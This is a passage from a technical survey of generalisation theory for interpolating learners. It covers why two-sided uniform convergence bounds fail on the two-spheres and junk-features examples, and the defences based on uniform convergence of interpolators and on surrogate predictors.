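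The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). For the bad dataset, Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point straight inwards or outwards onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The points are uniform on both spheres, so the new dataset has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new dataset, even when there were about 60,000, although it had not been trained to do so. Pictures of the decision boundary suggest this happens because the boundary bulges so far near a training point that both spheres fall on that point's side. Near a random test point, the boundary usually lies between the spheres, where it should.

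Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains that the bad points must correspond to the training points and must not be arbitrary. The bad dataset looks like a typical sample, which T cannot leave out, only if it meets this condition. Ordinary adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make a classifier fail, would therefore not have been enough. Earlier researchers had found such examples for the same kind of data by moving random test points in arbitrary directions.

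The effect disappeared when the outer radius was 2, where the network classified both the test data and the projected data perfectly. It also weakens when n becomes too large for the network's width and the input dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter reply informally to the radius-2 case that a bound has to hold for many distributions at once, because in practice nobody knows the data distribution exactly. Even if the boundary's irregularities are too small to reach either sphere, a different pair of spheres might fall within them, and the bound would have to cover that pair too.

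Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect to the output bias, a constant that the last layer adds to the network's output. They studied infinitely wide ReLU networks trained on squared loss, whose output f has an explicit formula. All other biases are zero, and the output bias has standard deviation β at the start of training. Moving an input x from radius r to radius r′ gives a new point Px, with output

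f(Px) = (r′/r)·f(x) + β²(1 − r′/r)·γ,

where γ depends on the training set but not on x.

At a training point, f equals the label, which is +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one. With radii 1 and 1.1, the output at the projection of an inner point is 1.1 − 0.1β²γ, and at the projection of an outer point it is about −0.91 + 0.09β²γ. When β²γ is between 0 and 10, both outputs keep the sign of the original label, so the network misclassifies every projected point. Once β²γ exceeds 11, it classifies all of them correctly. Even when β²γ is below 10, the network can classify fresh points correctly on both spheres if its outputs there are closer to zero than at training points.

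Bachmann and colleagues found sharp transitions of this kind, including a critical sample size beyond which the effect disappears. A larger output bias also removed it, in theory and in experiments. They concluded that the failure comes from combining this dataset with an architecture that favours an input's direction over its distance from the centre. So they questioned whether it matters for more realistic data, where direction carries information about the class.

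### The conjecture about deep networks

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that the pattern is general. On this view, stochastic gradient descent finds a decision boundary that is simple at a large scale but has many small irregularities near the training points. The large-scale shape produces the low test error, and the irregularities cause uniform convergence to fail.

Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate the idea with a very wide network, which behaves roughly like a linear model ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ on many fixed random features φ(x). The weights may split into w₁ + w₂, as in the linear example. The part w₁ would determine the predictions for almost all test inputs, and uniform convergence might give a good bound for it alone. The part w₂ would store patterns specific to the training sample and affect predictions only in improbable regions. They suggest that successful bounds for compressed or randomised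 networks may have worked by suppressing w₂. In the linear example, however, their theorem shows that a uniform bound for the simple part cannot be extended to the full classifier.

Such a split is hard to find in practice. For the two-spheres network, Bachmann and colleagues tried the natural candidate. They broke the kernel predictor into its eigenfunctions, which are independent component functions, and kept only some of them. When the output bias was too small, even the best selection misclassified the projected points. This removes the most obvious way to confirm the conjecture but does not refute it, since another split might work.

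### Versions for noisy regression

The classification examples have no label noise, so they do not show benign overfitting in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues extended the argument to the junk-features model, where the labels are noisy and the minimum-norm interpolator is consistent.

Take a sample with informative inputs X_S, junk inputs X_J and labels Y, and reverse the sign of all the junk inputs. The new sample is as likely as the old one. Let w̃ = (w̃_S, w̃_J) be the interpolator that the algorithm returns on it. Because w̃ fits the new sample exactly,

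X_S w̃_S − X_J w̃_J = Y.

On the original sample, its predictions are X_S w̃_S + X_J w̃_J, which equals 2X_S w̃_S − Y. Its errors there are

Y − (2X_S w̃_S − Y) = 2(Y − X_S w̃_S),

or twice whatever the informative weights leave unfitted. There are only d_S informative weights, so for large n they can absorb only a negligible share of the noise. The average squared error on the original sample is therefore at least 4σ² in the limit. The test risk of w̃ tends to σ², so the gap is at least 3σ².

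The theorem holds for any δ below 1/2 and for many algorithms besides the minimum-norm interpolator. It requires that the interpolator is consistent and that flipping the junk inputs leaves its informative weights unchanged. The interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights meets the second condition. So does the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the true weights w⋆. Computing this interpolator requires knowing w⋆, but the theorem still applies to it if it is consistent.

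A two-sided bound for these algorithms can never fall below 3σ², so it cannot prove consistency, which requires a bound that reaches σ². This is a weaker failure than in classification, where the bound is almost vacuous, because a bound of 3σ² can still be informative when the signal is large relative to the noise. With σ² = 1 and ‖w⋆‖ = 1, a guarantee of 3 is worse than the risk of 2 that comes from always predicting zero. If ‖w⋆‖² were 10, always predicting zero would have a risk of 11, and a guarantee of 3 would show that the interpolator had learned a great deal.

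Negrea and colleagues obtained a related result by reversing the label noise instead of the junk inputs. They replace each label ⟨w⋆, x⟩ + noise with ⟨w⋆, x⟩ − noise, which is equally likely when the noise is Gaussian. An interpolator of the new labels misses each original label by twice its noise term, so its average squared error on the original sample again tends to 4σ². Their result holds for the minimum-norm interpolator with Gaussian inputs and any covariance that satisfies the benign overfitting conditions, not only for the junk-features model.

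They state a smaller gap of more than 1.5σ², although they prove 2σ². The difference from 3σ² comes mostly from averaging. They consider collections of datasets with probability above 2/3 and count the gap of 3σ² only when the reversed dataset belongs to the collection. Their calculation of the error on the original sample doesn't require the interpolator to have minimum norm, so the same argument would apply to any consistent interpolator when the noise is symmetric.

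### How far the proofs reach

All these proofs rely on an exact symmetry, meaning a transformation of the training set that leaves the data distribution unchanged but makes the predictor fail on the transformed set. Gaussian noise and uniform spheres have such symmetries by construction. Nagarajan and Kolter found growing norms on MNIST, but they did not exhibit such a transformation for real images. They also state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

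Some later accounts claim more than Nagarajan and Kolter proved. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write that Nagarajan and Kolter prove that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. The theorems cover only particular distributions and algorithms, and the evidence for an ordinarily trained ReLU network is experimental. The stated reason is also wrong, because every predictor in the class H can have a test error of at most ε, so H need not contain models that merely memorise random labels. The memorisation argument comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used it against the class of all functions that a network can express. Leroux and colleagues also define the gap as one-sided, and the one-sided gap over such a class H is at most ε.

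Popular accounts have used stronger language. An April 2026 blog post on the random-label experiment is titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, although its author admits that this is "a bit of an exaggeration". In a later post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same author still calls the papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter bombshells, but finds parts of the theory of infinitely wide and deep networks more interesting than expected. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) is closer to what the proofs support. It states that uniform bounds sometimes do not match observed scaling, and concludes that no single classical mechanism should be expected to explain all generalisation.

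The theorems apply to classes fixed before the sample is seen, so an explanation could still use worst-case bounds over a class that depends on the sample. In each construction, the large gap comes from testing a predictor on a dataset it does not fit, so a class restricted to interpolators of the actual sample would exclude that predictor.

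## The defence that bounds only predictors with zero training error

The predictors that defeated two-sided bounds all had large training errors, so Zhou and colleagues proposed leaving such predictors out. They looked for the largest test risk among predictors that fit the sample exactly and have norm at most B:

sup { L(w) : ‖w‖ ≤ B and L̂(w) = 0 }.

Bounding this quantity is called uniform convergence of interpolators. Every member of the class has zero training error, so its generalisation gap equals its test risk, and one-sided and two-sided bounds are the same. If B is at least the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ, the bound applies to ŵ.

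### Origins in noiseless learning

Restricting the class to perfect fits is an old technique, which Koehler and colleagues trace to a 1982 book by Vladimir Vapnik and a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. It suits problems in which some predictor in the class makes no errors.

A short calculation shows what the restriction gains. Suppose the class contains M classifiers. A classifier with an error rate above ε labels all n training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such classifier in the class does so is therefore at most M e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

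ε = log(M/δ)/n.

If a thousand people each answer 10,000 questions, then at 95% confidence everyone with a perfect score has a true error rate of at most 0.1%. The general bound, which also covers people with imperfect scores, allowed a gap of 2.3 percentage points between the observed and true error rates.

When labels are noisy, the true weights w⋆ do not fit them exactly, so a class of interpolators excludes the best predictor. Proving consistency also requires a bound that converges to exactly σ² instead of zero.

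### The exact worst case in the junk-features model

The weight vectors that interpolate a sample form a flat surface of dimension p − n, where p is the number of weights. The minimum-norm interpolator ŵ is the point on this surface closest to the origin. A ball of radius B around the origin intersects the surface in a smaller ball centred on ŵ, whose squared radius is B² − ‖ŵ‖² by Pythagoras' theorem. Every interpolator in the ball of radius B therefore has the form ŵ + u, where ‖u‖² ≤ B² − ‖ŵ‖² and Xu = 0, so adding u changes no prediction on the training inputs.

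The worst test risk depends on how much such a hidden change can alter predictions on fresh inputs. Zhou and colleagues define κ as the largest variance of ⟨u, x⟩ over all u of length 1 with Xu = 0. They proved that

worst risk = L(ŵ) + κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²) + R,

where the remainder R lies between zero and 2√((L(ŵ) − σ²) · κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²)). If ŵ is consistent and the middle term stays bounded, R vanishes. The proof has to maximise a convex function, which is usually hard. With only one quadratic constraint, however, the problem has an equivalent dual problem in a single variable.

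In the junk-features model, κ depends on how large the junk weights must be to hide a false weight on the training data. A false weight a on one informative input changes the predictions at the n training points by a vector of squared length about a²n. Cancelling this vector requires junk weights of squared norm a²n/λ, just as absorbing a residual of that size would. The false weight and junk weights together form a direction of length 1 when a²(1 + n/λ) = 1, so a² = λ/(n + λ). On fresh inputs the junk weights no longer cancel the false weight, which adds a² to the risk. When λ is much smaller than n, κ is therefore about λ/n.

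The squared norm of ŵ is about σ²n/λ, so κ‖ŵ‖² tends to σ². For a ball of radius α‖ŵ‖, with α at least 1, the worst risk tends to

σ² + (α² − 1)σ² = α²σ².

Zhou and colleagues proved that this limit is exact whenever λ grows more slowly than n. An interpolator with 1.1 times the minimum norm has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit, and one with twice the minimum norm at most 4σ². Exceeding the minimum norm by a fixed amount c adds about 2cσ√(λ/n) to the risk, which tends to zero.

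Combining low norm with interpolation gives a useful bound, but neither condition is enough alone. The norm ball also contains predictors that do not interpolate and have unbounded generalisation gaps, and interpolators can have arbitrarily large risk if their norm is not limited.

The formula for the worst risk contains L(ŵ), so it cannot by itself prove that ŵ is consistent. Zhou and colleagues solved this with a second reference point, the interpolator with the lowest test risk. Computing this minimum-risk interpolator requires knowing w⋆ and Σ, but its expected risk is σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n), which tends to σ² as the number of junk inputs grows. Among interpolators whose norm is no larger than that of the minimum-risk interpolator, the worst has a risk that exceeds the minimum by between κ and 4κ times the difference between the minimum-risk interpolator's squared norm and ‖ŵ‖².

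When n = 10,000, λ = 100, σ² = 1, ‖w⋆‖ = 1 and there are five informative inputs, the average squared norm is 101.00 for the lowest-risk interpolator and 100.94 for ŵ. κ is about 0.01, so the excess is at most about 0.0024. Since ŵ belongs to this class, it must be nearly optimal too.

### Why an earlier bound was too loose

The result for the junk-features model led Zhou and colleagues to suggest a general formula. For interpolators with norm at most B, they speculated that

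worst risk ≤ B² E‖x‖²/n + a vanishing term

holds quite widely. A bound of nearly this form already existed. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, studied losses whose second derivative is at most a constant H, which is 2 for the squared error.

Their starting point addresses the factor for the steepness of the loss, which ruined the standard norm-ball bound. A smooth loss that is never negative cannot be steep where it is small: its slope is at most √(4H · loss). The standard bound adds 2D times the Rademacher complexity to the training error, where D is the greatest slope. As a heuristic, replace D by √(4H · L(w)) and set the training error to zero. Solving for L(w) then gives

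L(w) ≤ 16H · (Rademacher complexity)².

For the norm ball, the squared complexity is at most B² times the largest squared input length, divided by n. The heuristic therefore has the right form, but its factor for the squared error is 32, and consistency requires 1.

The rigorous version has a far larger factor. For interpolators, the theorem of Srebro and colleagues reads

L(w) ≤ K · (H log³ n · complexity² + b log(1/δ)/n),

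where b limits how much the loss can vary and K is a constant below 100,000. For the squared error, the factor on the squared complexity is thus up to 200,000 log³ n. (The steps of the published proof actually multiply out to more, about 577,000 log³(64n).) At n = 10,000, 200,000 log³ n is about 156 million. If B²‖x‖²/n is close to σ², the guarantee is then about 156 million times σ², and it gets worse as n grows because of the logarithm.

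Most of this comes from an indirect proof. Srebro and colleagues convert the Rademacher complexity of the losses into covering numbers, which count how many small balls it takes to cover a class. They then convert these into the fat-shattering dimension of the predictors, and that back into Rademacher complexity. These conversions add constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes a bounded loss, which Gaussian noise violates.

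None of this mattered for their purpose of finding how fast the excess risk falls. In a noiseless problem with fixed B, the bound falls as 1/n up to logarithms, whatever the constant. Zhou and colleagues thought a much tighter version was likely because the proof was so indirect.

### The Gaussian-width theorem

Koehler and colleagues proved the conjectured formula for Gaussian inputs, with a leading constant of 1. The formula follows from a more general theorem about any compact set 𝒦 of weight vectors. The theorem measures a set's size in two ways. The Gaussian width W is the expected largest absolute inner product between a standard Gaussian vector and a member of the set. The radius is the length of the longest member.

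The first step splits the covariance matrix as Σ = Σ₁ + Σ₂, assigning each principal direction of the inputs to one of two groups. Typically Σ₁ contains a few strong directions and Σ₂ many weak ones. The rank of Σ₁ is the number of directions in the first group. The second step drops the components of every weight vector in 𝒦 along the strong directions and multiplies its component along each weak direction by the standard deviation of the inputs in that direction. The length of each vector in the resulting set, Σ₂^(1/2)𝒦, measures how much the weak directions make that predictor's output vary.

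For δ of at most 1/4, let

β = C · (√(log(1/δ)/n) + √(rank(Σ₁)/n)), with C at most 66.

If β is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolator w in 𝒦 satisfies

L(w) ≤ ((1 + β)/n) · [W + (rad + s) · √(2 log(32/δ))]².

Here W and rad are the width and radius of Σ₂^(1/2)𝒦, and s is the standard deviation of the part of the true signal in the weak directions. When W is much larger than rad and s, the bound is close to W²/n.

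For the norm ball, the largest inner product is easy to find. If H is a standard Gaussian vector, it equals B times the length of Σ₂^(1/2)H. Its mean is at most B√Tr(Σ₂), where the trace Tr(Σ₂) is the total variance of the weak directions. As long as B is at least ‖w⋆‖, the theorem then gives, for every interpolator in the ball,

L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² Tr(Σ₂)/n.

The correction γ has the same two terms as β, plus a third, 66√(log(1/δ)/r(Σ₂)). Here r(Σ₂) is the effective rank of the weak directions, which is their total variance divided by the largest variance among them. This bound also requires γ to be at most 1.

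The leading term no longer includes the strong directions, although errors in them raise the test risk. When there are few strong directions, such errors show up in the sample, so the bound accounts for them only through the small quantity √(rank(Σ₁)/n).

The split changes the bound substantially in the junk-features example with n = 10,000 and λ = 100. If the five informative directions stay in Σ₂, the radius is B, about 10, and the bound at δ = 1/4 is about 1.9 before the factor 1 + β. Moving them to Σ₁ leaves only junk directions in Σ₂. The radius then tends to zero as the number of junk directions grows, and the bound drops to about 1.01.

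The conjecture in its original form, with E‖x‖² in place of Tr(Σ₂), follows from a split that uses no knowledge of the covariance. If Σ₁ contains the k strongest directions, the errors are of order √(k/n) and 1/√k. They balance when k is about √n, leaving a correction of order n^(−1/4), which vanishes slowly.

### How the proof avoids a constant factor

The proof starts by restating interpolation as a set of random linear equations. Let X = ZΣ^(1/2), where Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussians, and let v = Σ^(1/2)(w − w⋆). The test risk of w is then σ² + ‖v‖², and w interpolates the training data if and only if Zv = ξ, where ξ is the vector of the n noise terms. The proof then has to find how large ‖v‖ can be when v satisfies these n equations and w lies in 𝒦.

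Lagrange multipliers turn the equations into a penalty. The problem becomes to maximise over v, after minimising over u, the expression

⟨u, Zv⟩ − ⟨u, ξ⟩ + ‖v‖².

If any equation fails, some choice of u drives the expression to minus infinity, so only exact solutions count.

The difficult term is ⟨u, Zv⟩, which involves all n × p random entries of Z. The Gaussian minimax theorem, which goes back to Yehoram Gordon in 1985, compares this problem with a simpler one that replaces ⟨u, Zv⟩ with ‖v‖⟨G, u⟩ + ‖u‖⟨H, v⟩, where G and H are independent Gaussian vectors with n and p entries. The probability that the original maximum exceeds a given level is at most twice the probability that the simpler one reaches it. This step therefore at most doubles the failure probability and does not loosen the bound on the risk, whereas standard proofs loosen the bound by constant factors.

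Minimising over u in the simpler problem replaces the n equations by one condition: the length of ξ − ‖v‖G must be at most ⟨H, v⟩. The vectors ξ and G are independent, so for large n they are nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths of about σ²n and n. The squared length of ξ − ‖v‖G is therefore about n(σ² + ‖v‖²), which is n times the test risk. The condition becomes

L(w) ≤ ⟨H, v⟩²/n, approximately.

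A predictor with high risk can thus fit the whole sample only if v is unusually well aligned with the random vector H. The Gaussian width limits this alignment for every member of the set, which gives the bound W²/n.

This last step requires the largest inner product to stay close to its mean, and a few high-variance directions can prevent that. Koehler and colleagues therefore apply the minimax theorem only to the low-variance directions. There are few high-variance directions, so the sample covariance is accurate in them. The comparison relies on Gaussian inputs, but the noise may have any distribution with similarly light tails.

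### The norm needed to fit the noise

To apply the theorem to ŵ, one must know the radius of a ball that contains it. In a talk, Koehler and colleagues describe this step as calculating the smallest norm of any predictor that fits the data perfectly.

One way to interpolate is to add to w⋆ a vector that fits the noise alone. By the triangle inequality, ‖ŵ‖ is at most ‖w⋆‖ plus the length of the shortest such vector. Finding that vector is a convex problem, and for convex problems a later version of the minimax theorem also gives a comparison in the opposite direction. It is then enough to exhibit one vector that satisfies the single condition in the simpler problem. Koehler and colleagues take the random vector Σ₂^(1/2)H, which lies in the weak directions, and scale it until the condition holds. The result is

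‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w⋆‖ + √(1 + ε) · σ√(n/Tr(Σ₂)).

The correction ε vanishes as n and r(Σ₂) grow and n/R(Σ₂) tends to zero, where R(Σ₂) is the other effective rank of the weak directions. The ratio n/R(Σ₂) appears because the noise-fitting vector adds to the test risk, and a higher risk makes the condition harder to satisfy.

Using this norm as B in the bound for the ball gives

L(ŵ) ≤ (1 + γ)(1 + ε) · (σ + ‖w⋆‖√(Tr(Σ₂)/n))².

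The variance of the weak directions cancels from the noise term. Raising this variance increases the error that a junk weight of a given size causes on fresh inputs, but it reduces the squared norm needed to fit the noise by the same factor.

The right-hand side tends to σ² if some sequence of splits makes rank(Σ₁)/n, ‖w⋆‖²Tr(Σ₂)/n and n/R(Σ₂) all tend to zero. These are the conditions for benign overfitting in slightly relaxed form. Bartlett and colleagues derived their conditions from the explicit formula for ŵ, while this derivation uses only the norm of ŵ and the fact that ŵ interpolates. The result also gives the exact constant for Gaussian regression, which Belkin had doubted any uniform bound could do.

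The derivation gives a slower rate than the direct analysis. Its correction for the strong directions is of order √(rank(Σ₁)/n) rather than rank(Σ₁)/n. With five strong directions and 10,000 examples, these are 0.022 and 0.0005 before constants. Koehler and colleagues consider the difference minor in most cases and unimportant for their main aim, which was to show that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting.

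### The bound at ordinary sample sizes

The junk-features example with five informative inputs shows how tight the leading term is and how much the corrections add. The sample size is again 10,000, with λ = 100, σ² = 1, ‖w⋆‖ = 1 and a number of junk inputs that tends to infinity. The junk directions form Σ₂, so Tr(Σ₂) = 100. The average squared norm of ŵ is 100.94, and the leading term is

100.94 × 100 / 10,000 ≈ 1.01.

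| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 1 |
| Test risk of ŵ | about 1.0006 |
| Leading term with the exact average norm | about 1.01 |
| Leading term with the general norm bound | 1.21 |
| Test risk of always predicting zero | 2 |
| Full theorem without a split, at δ = 1/4 | about 3.4 |

The rise from 1.01 to 1.21 comes from the triangle inequality, which adds the lengths of w⋆ and the noise-fitting vector to give 1 + 10 = 11. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the true norm is about √(1 + 100), or 10.05. The rise vanishes as n grows if λ grows more slowly than n.

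The corrections are much more costly. With the proved constant of 66 and δ = 1/4,

β = 66 × (√(1.386/n) + √(5/n)) ≈ 225/√n.

At n = 10,000, β is 2.25, but the theorem requires it to be at most 1. With this split, the theorem applies only from about 51,000 examples. At that size, the factor 1 + β roughly doubles a leading term that is already slightly above 1, so the guarantee is no better than the risk of always predicting zero. Reducing β to 0.1 takes about five million examples. These figures are for a confidence of only 75%; at 95%, the theorem applies only from about 69,000 examples.

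An intermediate step of the proof has smaller constants, 33 and 18, but a larger logarithm. Using that step lowers the threshold at 75% confidence to about 13,900 examples, which is still above 10,000. Leaving the informative directions in Σ₂ removes the term √(5/n), and the theorem then applies from about 6,000 examples. But at n = 10,000 its upper bound on the risk is about 3.4, which is higher than the risk of always predicting zero.

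The theorem therefore applies in the limit but gives no guarantee for a model trained on 10,000 examples. Koehler and colleagues illustrate the bound with simulations at n = 200, far below the range where the theorem applies. They plot only the leading term, which they label an asymptotic bound.

The large corrections come from the method of proof, not from bad predictors in the class. For the junk-features model with n = 10,000, the exact formula of Zhou and colleagues gives a worst risk of about 1.2 among interpolators of norm at most 11, close to the leading term of 1.21 for the same ball.

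### Whether the class may depend on the sample

Uniform convergence usually concerns a class of predictors fixed in advance, but a class that contains only interpolators of the sample depends on the sample. For this reason, a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhou and colleagues called its definition of uniform convergence "alternative data-based". One might object that the defence succeeds only by changing what uniform convergence means.

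Zhou and colleagues agree that their notion of uniform convergence is weaker than the one in the impossibility results, but reply that it has long been standard where zero training error is expected. Valiant used it for the first guarantees of this kind, and a textbook by Mehryar Mohri and colleagues introduces the term "uniform convergence bound" with a theorem about perfect fits. Danica Sutherland, a co-author of both papers, gives the same answer in *Does any of this stuff even work?*, a 2022 UBC lecture.

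The bound has an equivalent form in which the class is fixed as the whole ball. For every w in the ball, if L̂(w) = 0, then L(w) is at most the bound. The sample enters only through the condition on the training error. The theorem of Srebro and colleagues also covers every predictor in a fixed class, but it allows a larger gap for those with larger training error.

So the first objection is largely about terminology. Nagarajan and Kolter's impossibility theorem still holds for bounds that use one number to limit the absolute gap across the whole class. But the historical precedent does not show that the weaker notion works on noisy data, because Vapnik and Valiant studied problems in which the bound falls to zero and so did not need exact constants. The result that uniform convergence of interpolators can be tight enough for noisy regression was new. Zhou and colleagues proved it for the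 junk-features model, and Koehler and colleagues proved it for Gaussian regression in general.

### Whether the class contains more than one predictor

When B equals ‖ŵ‖, the ball touches the surface of interpolators at a single point. The class then contains only ŵ, so its worst risk is the risk of ŵ, as Zhou and colleagues themselves point out. A uniform bound over one predictor adds nothing to a direct analysis of that predictor, so on this objection the claim to have explained benign overfitting by uniform convergence is trivial.

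The objection fails because the Gaussian-width theorem bounds the risk of all interpolators in a ball of any radius B that is at least ‖w⋆‖, and its proof never refers to ŵ. The separate norm bound then gives a radius somewhat larger than ‖ŵ‖. In the example, this radius is about 11, while ‖ŵ‖, the minimum norm, is 10.05. The interpolators in the larger ball form a (p − n)-dimensional ball of radius about 4.5 around ŵ.

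A bound for the other interpolators is useful in practice because training rarely finds the exact minimum norm. Even in linear regression, gradient descent reaches ŵ only if its starting point has no component orthogonal to the training inputs. Any such component stays in the weights throughout training because it doesn't affect the predictions on the training examples. In the example, a component of this kind with length 1 would raise the test risk by at most about 0.015. For models without a closed-form solution, an approximately minimal norm is usually the best one can achieve.

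A bound over many interpolators also helps to identify what makes an interpolator predict well. In a talk on their paper, Zhou and colleagues noted that the original analysis of benign overfitting did not use the fact that ŵ has minimum norm, and asked whether low norm was really the key. A result about ŵ alone cannot answer this, because some other property of ŵ might be responsible. The uniform result shows that, for Gaussian data satisfying the benign overfitting conditions, any interpolator with nearly minimal norm predicts well.

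However, if the norm exceeds the minimum by a fixed percentage, the guarantee stays above σ² no matter how large the sample is. This limit applies to the worst interpolators, which are rare in the junk-features model. Only a few hidden directions, one for each informative input, carry a false weight large enough to matter. A random hidden change falls almost entirely on the junk weights, which barely affect predictions on new data. Most interpolators with 1.1 times the minimum norm therefore have a test risk close to σ², although the worst reaches 1.21σ².

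## The defence that bounds a substitute predictor

Uniform convergence of interpolators bounds the learned predictor itself by narrowing the class around it. Negrea and colleagues keep two-sided bounds over a class fixed in advance, and accept that no such bound works for the interpolator. They instead bound a surrogate, a predictor with nearly the same test risk that depends less on the details of the sample.

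### What the substitution costs

Let f be the learned predictor and g the surrogate. Adding and subtracting the errors of g gives

L(f) − L̂(f) = [L(f) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(f)].

The risk difference L(f) − L(g) is the difference in expected error on fresh data between f and its surrogate g. Uniform convergence helps only with the surrogate's own gap, L(g) − L̂(g), so a proof has to bound the risk difference by other means. If f interpolates, L̂(f) is zero, and the last bracket, L̂(g) − L̂(f), is the surrogate's training error. This is usually positive, because a surrogate that depends less on the sample no longer fits every label.

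Replacing the interpolator with a surrogate removes the need for exact constants, because the surrogate's generalisation gap, unlike the interpolator's, can tend to zero. The σ² is instead part of the surrogate's training error, which is often easy to calculate exactly.

Negrea and colleagues also had to adapt the definition of uniform convergence. A class is Glivenko–Cantelli if the worst gap over the class tends to zero as n grows, with the class and the distribution held fixed. In interpolation problems both usually change with n, because a larger sample needs a larger model to fit it. They therefore define a structural Glivenko–Cantelli property for a sequence of classes, each with its own distribution and sample size. The sequence has the property if the expected worst absolute gap tends to zero. They look for surrogates whose classes have this property when the classes of learned predictors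 do not.

### Regression with the label noise removed

For linear regression, the surrogate ŵ₀ is the minimum-norm interpolator of the same inputs with noise-free labels Xw⋆. Computing it would require knowing w⋆, which is unknown in practice, but it can still be used in a proof. It is the projection of w⋆ onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm is at most ‖w⋆‖ for any sample size.

This limit on the norm prevents the divergence that Zhou and colleagues found in the norm ball. The squared distance from w⋆ is at most ‖w⋆‖² for the surrogates, whereas it could reach about σ²n/λ in the norm ball. In the junk-features example with n = 10,000, λ = 100, five informative inputs and σ² = ‖w⋆‖ = 1, the worst gap over all surrogates is at most about 0.35, compared with about 10 for the norm ball.

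The bad datasets are also harmless for the surrogate, because its junk weights store no noise. The surrogate from a sample with reversed junk inputs has an average squared error of about σ² + 0.0004 on the original sample, compared with 4σ² for the interpolator.

The interpolator differs from the surrogate by the weights that fit the noise alone,

ŵ − ŵ₀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

In the example, this difference has length about 10, so the two weight vectors are far apart, but they give almost the same predictions on fresh inputs. The test risk of ŵ splits as follows.

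| Part of the test risk | Approximate value | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's training error on the noisy labels | 1 | average of the squared noise |
| Surrogate's generalisation gap | 0.0001 | uniform convergence, which guarantees at most about 0.35 |
| Extra risk from fitting the noise | 0.0005 | direct calculation |

For Gaussian data in general, Negrea and colleagues obtain

E L(ŵ) ≤ σ² + C(σ² + ‖w⋆‖² μ₁ max{√r(0), r(0)/√n})/√n + cσ²(k⋆/n + n/R(k⋆)),

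where C and c are constants. Uniform convergence of the surrogates supplies the term with C. The term with c comes from the calculation by Bartlett and colleagues of how much the fitted noise affects predictions. (Negrea and colleagues write the risk difference without a cross term between signal and noise. That term has mean zero, so the bound on the expected risk still holds.)

The uniform convergence term needs only r(0)/n to tend to zero, while the conditions that make the noise harmless enter through the direct calculation. Suppose that the junk inputs have total variance √n but are only twice as numerous as the examples. The surrogates' worst gap still tends to zero, but there are too few junk inputs to spread the noise thinly, and the interpolator's test risk tends to 2σ². Uniform convergence of the surrogates can therefore hold whether the overfitting is benign or harmful.

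Negrea and colleagues describe their method as separating the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the part it does not. They argue that the original proof of benign overfitting, by Bartlett and colleagues, already made this split by separating bias from variance, though it did not mention a surrogate. This reading is reasonable because the signal part rests on the covariance error ‖Σ − Σ̂‖, which is the largest error in the sample variance over all directions. A bound on that error is a form of uniform convergence.

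The first version of the paper claimed the structural Glivenko–Cantelli property and a new risk bound under slightly weaker conditions than those of Bartlett and colleagues. Alexander Tsigler, a co-author of the benign overfitting theorem, pointed out an error, which Negrea and colleagues traced to a missing hypothesis in a technical lemma. The corrected result assumes the original benign overfitting conditions and a bounded ‖w⋆‖²μ₁, so it reinterprets the theorem but does not extend it to new cases.

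### Forgetting part of each training input

Many problems have no label noise to remove, so Negrea and colleagues give a more general recipe. They keep some of the information in the training sample, redraw the rest from its conditional distribution given what they kept, and retrain. The surrogate Q is the resulting distribution over predictors, and its errors are averages over that distribution.

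The learned predictor f is itself one draw from Q, so the two have the same expected test risk and the risk difference vanishes. For an interpolator this leaves

E L(f) = E L̂(Q) + E[L(Q) − L̂(Q)].

They test the recipe on their bit-string classifier, which errs only on the bitwise complements of its training inputs. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input. For each prediction, it redraws those bits, relabels the inputs using the true rule and reruns the learning algorithm.

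The original classifier always errs on the complement of a training input. The surrogate errs there only if the redrawn bits match the forgotten ones, which has probability 2^(−k), or if another training input interferes, which is very rare. Forgetting the bits therefore spreads each error over 2^k strings. The total probability of error stays the same, but a dataset of complements no longer contains all the errors.

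A uniform bound has to cover more than this one bad dataset. In the worst case, all n training inputs agree on the bits that the surrogate keeps, and its error probability at a single string can then reach about n/2^k. So 2^k has to be well above n. With 1,000 training examples and strings of 40 bits, the results of Negrea and colleagues give these values:

| Bits forgotten | Expected error on the complements, at most about | Uniform bound on the surrogate's gap |
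|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | above 1 |
| 14 | 0.00006 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.007 |

The number of bits to forget grows with the logarithm of n and barely grows with the length of the strings. For strings of 1,000 bits, forgetting 20 bits lowers the bound to about 0.05. Negrea and colleagues note that their proof technique may require forgetting more bits than necessary.

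The example shows that discarding a little information can restore uniform convergence, but it does not show that the surrogate is needed. Counting the strings on which the original classifier errs gives the bound of about one in a billion, while the surrogate argument with 20 discarded bits gives a much weaker bound of 0.007.

### Choices that make the argument circular

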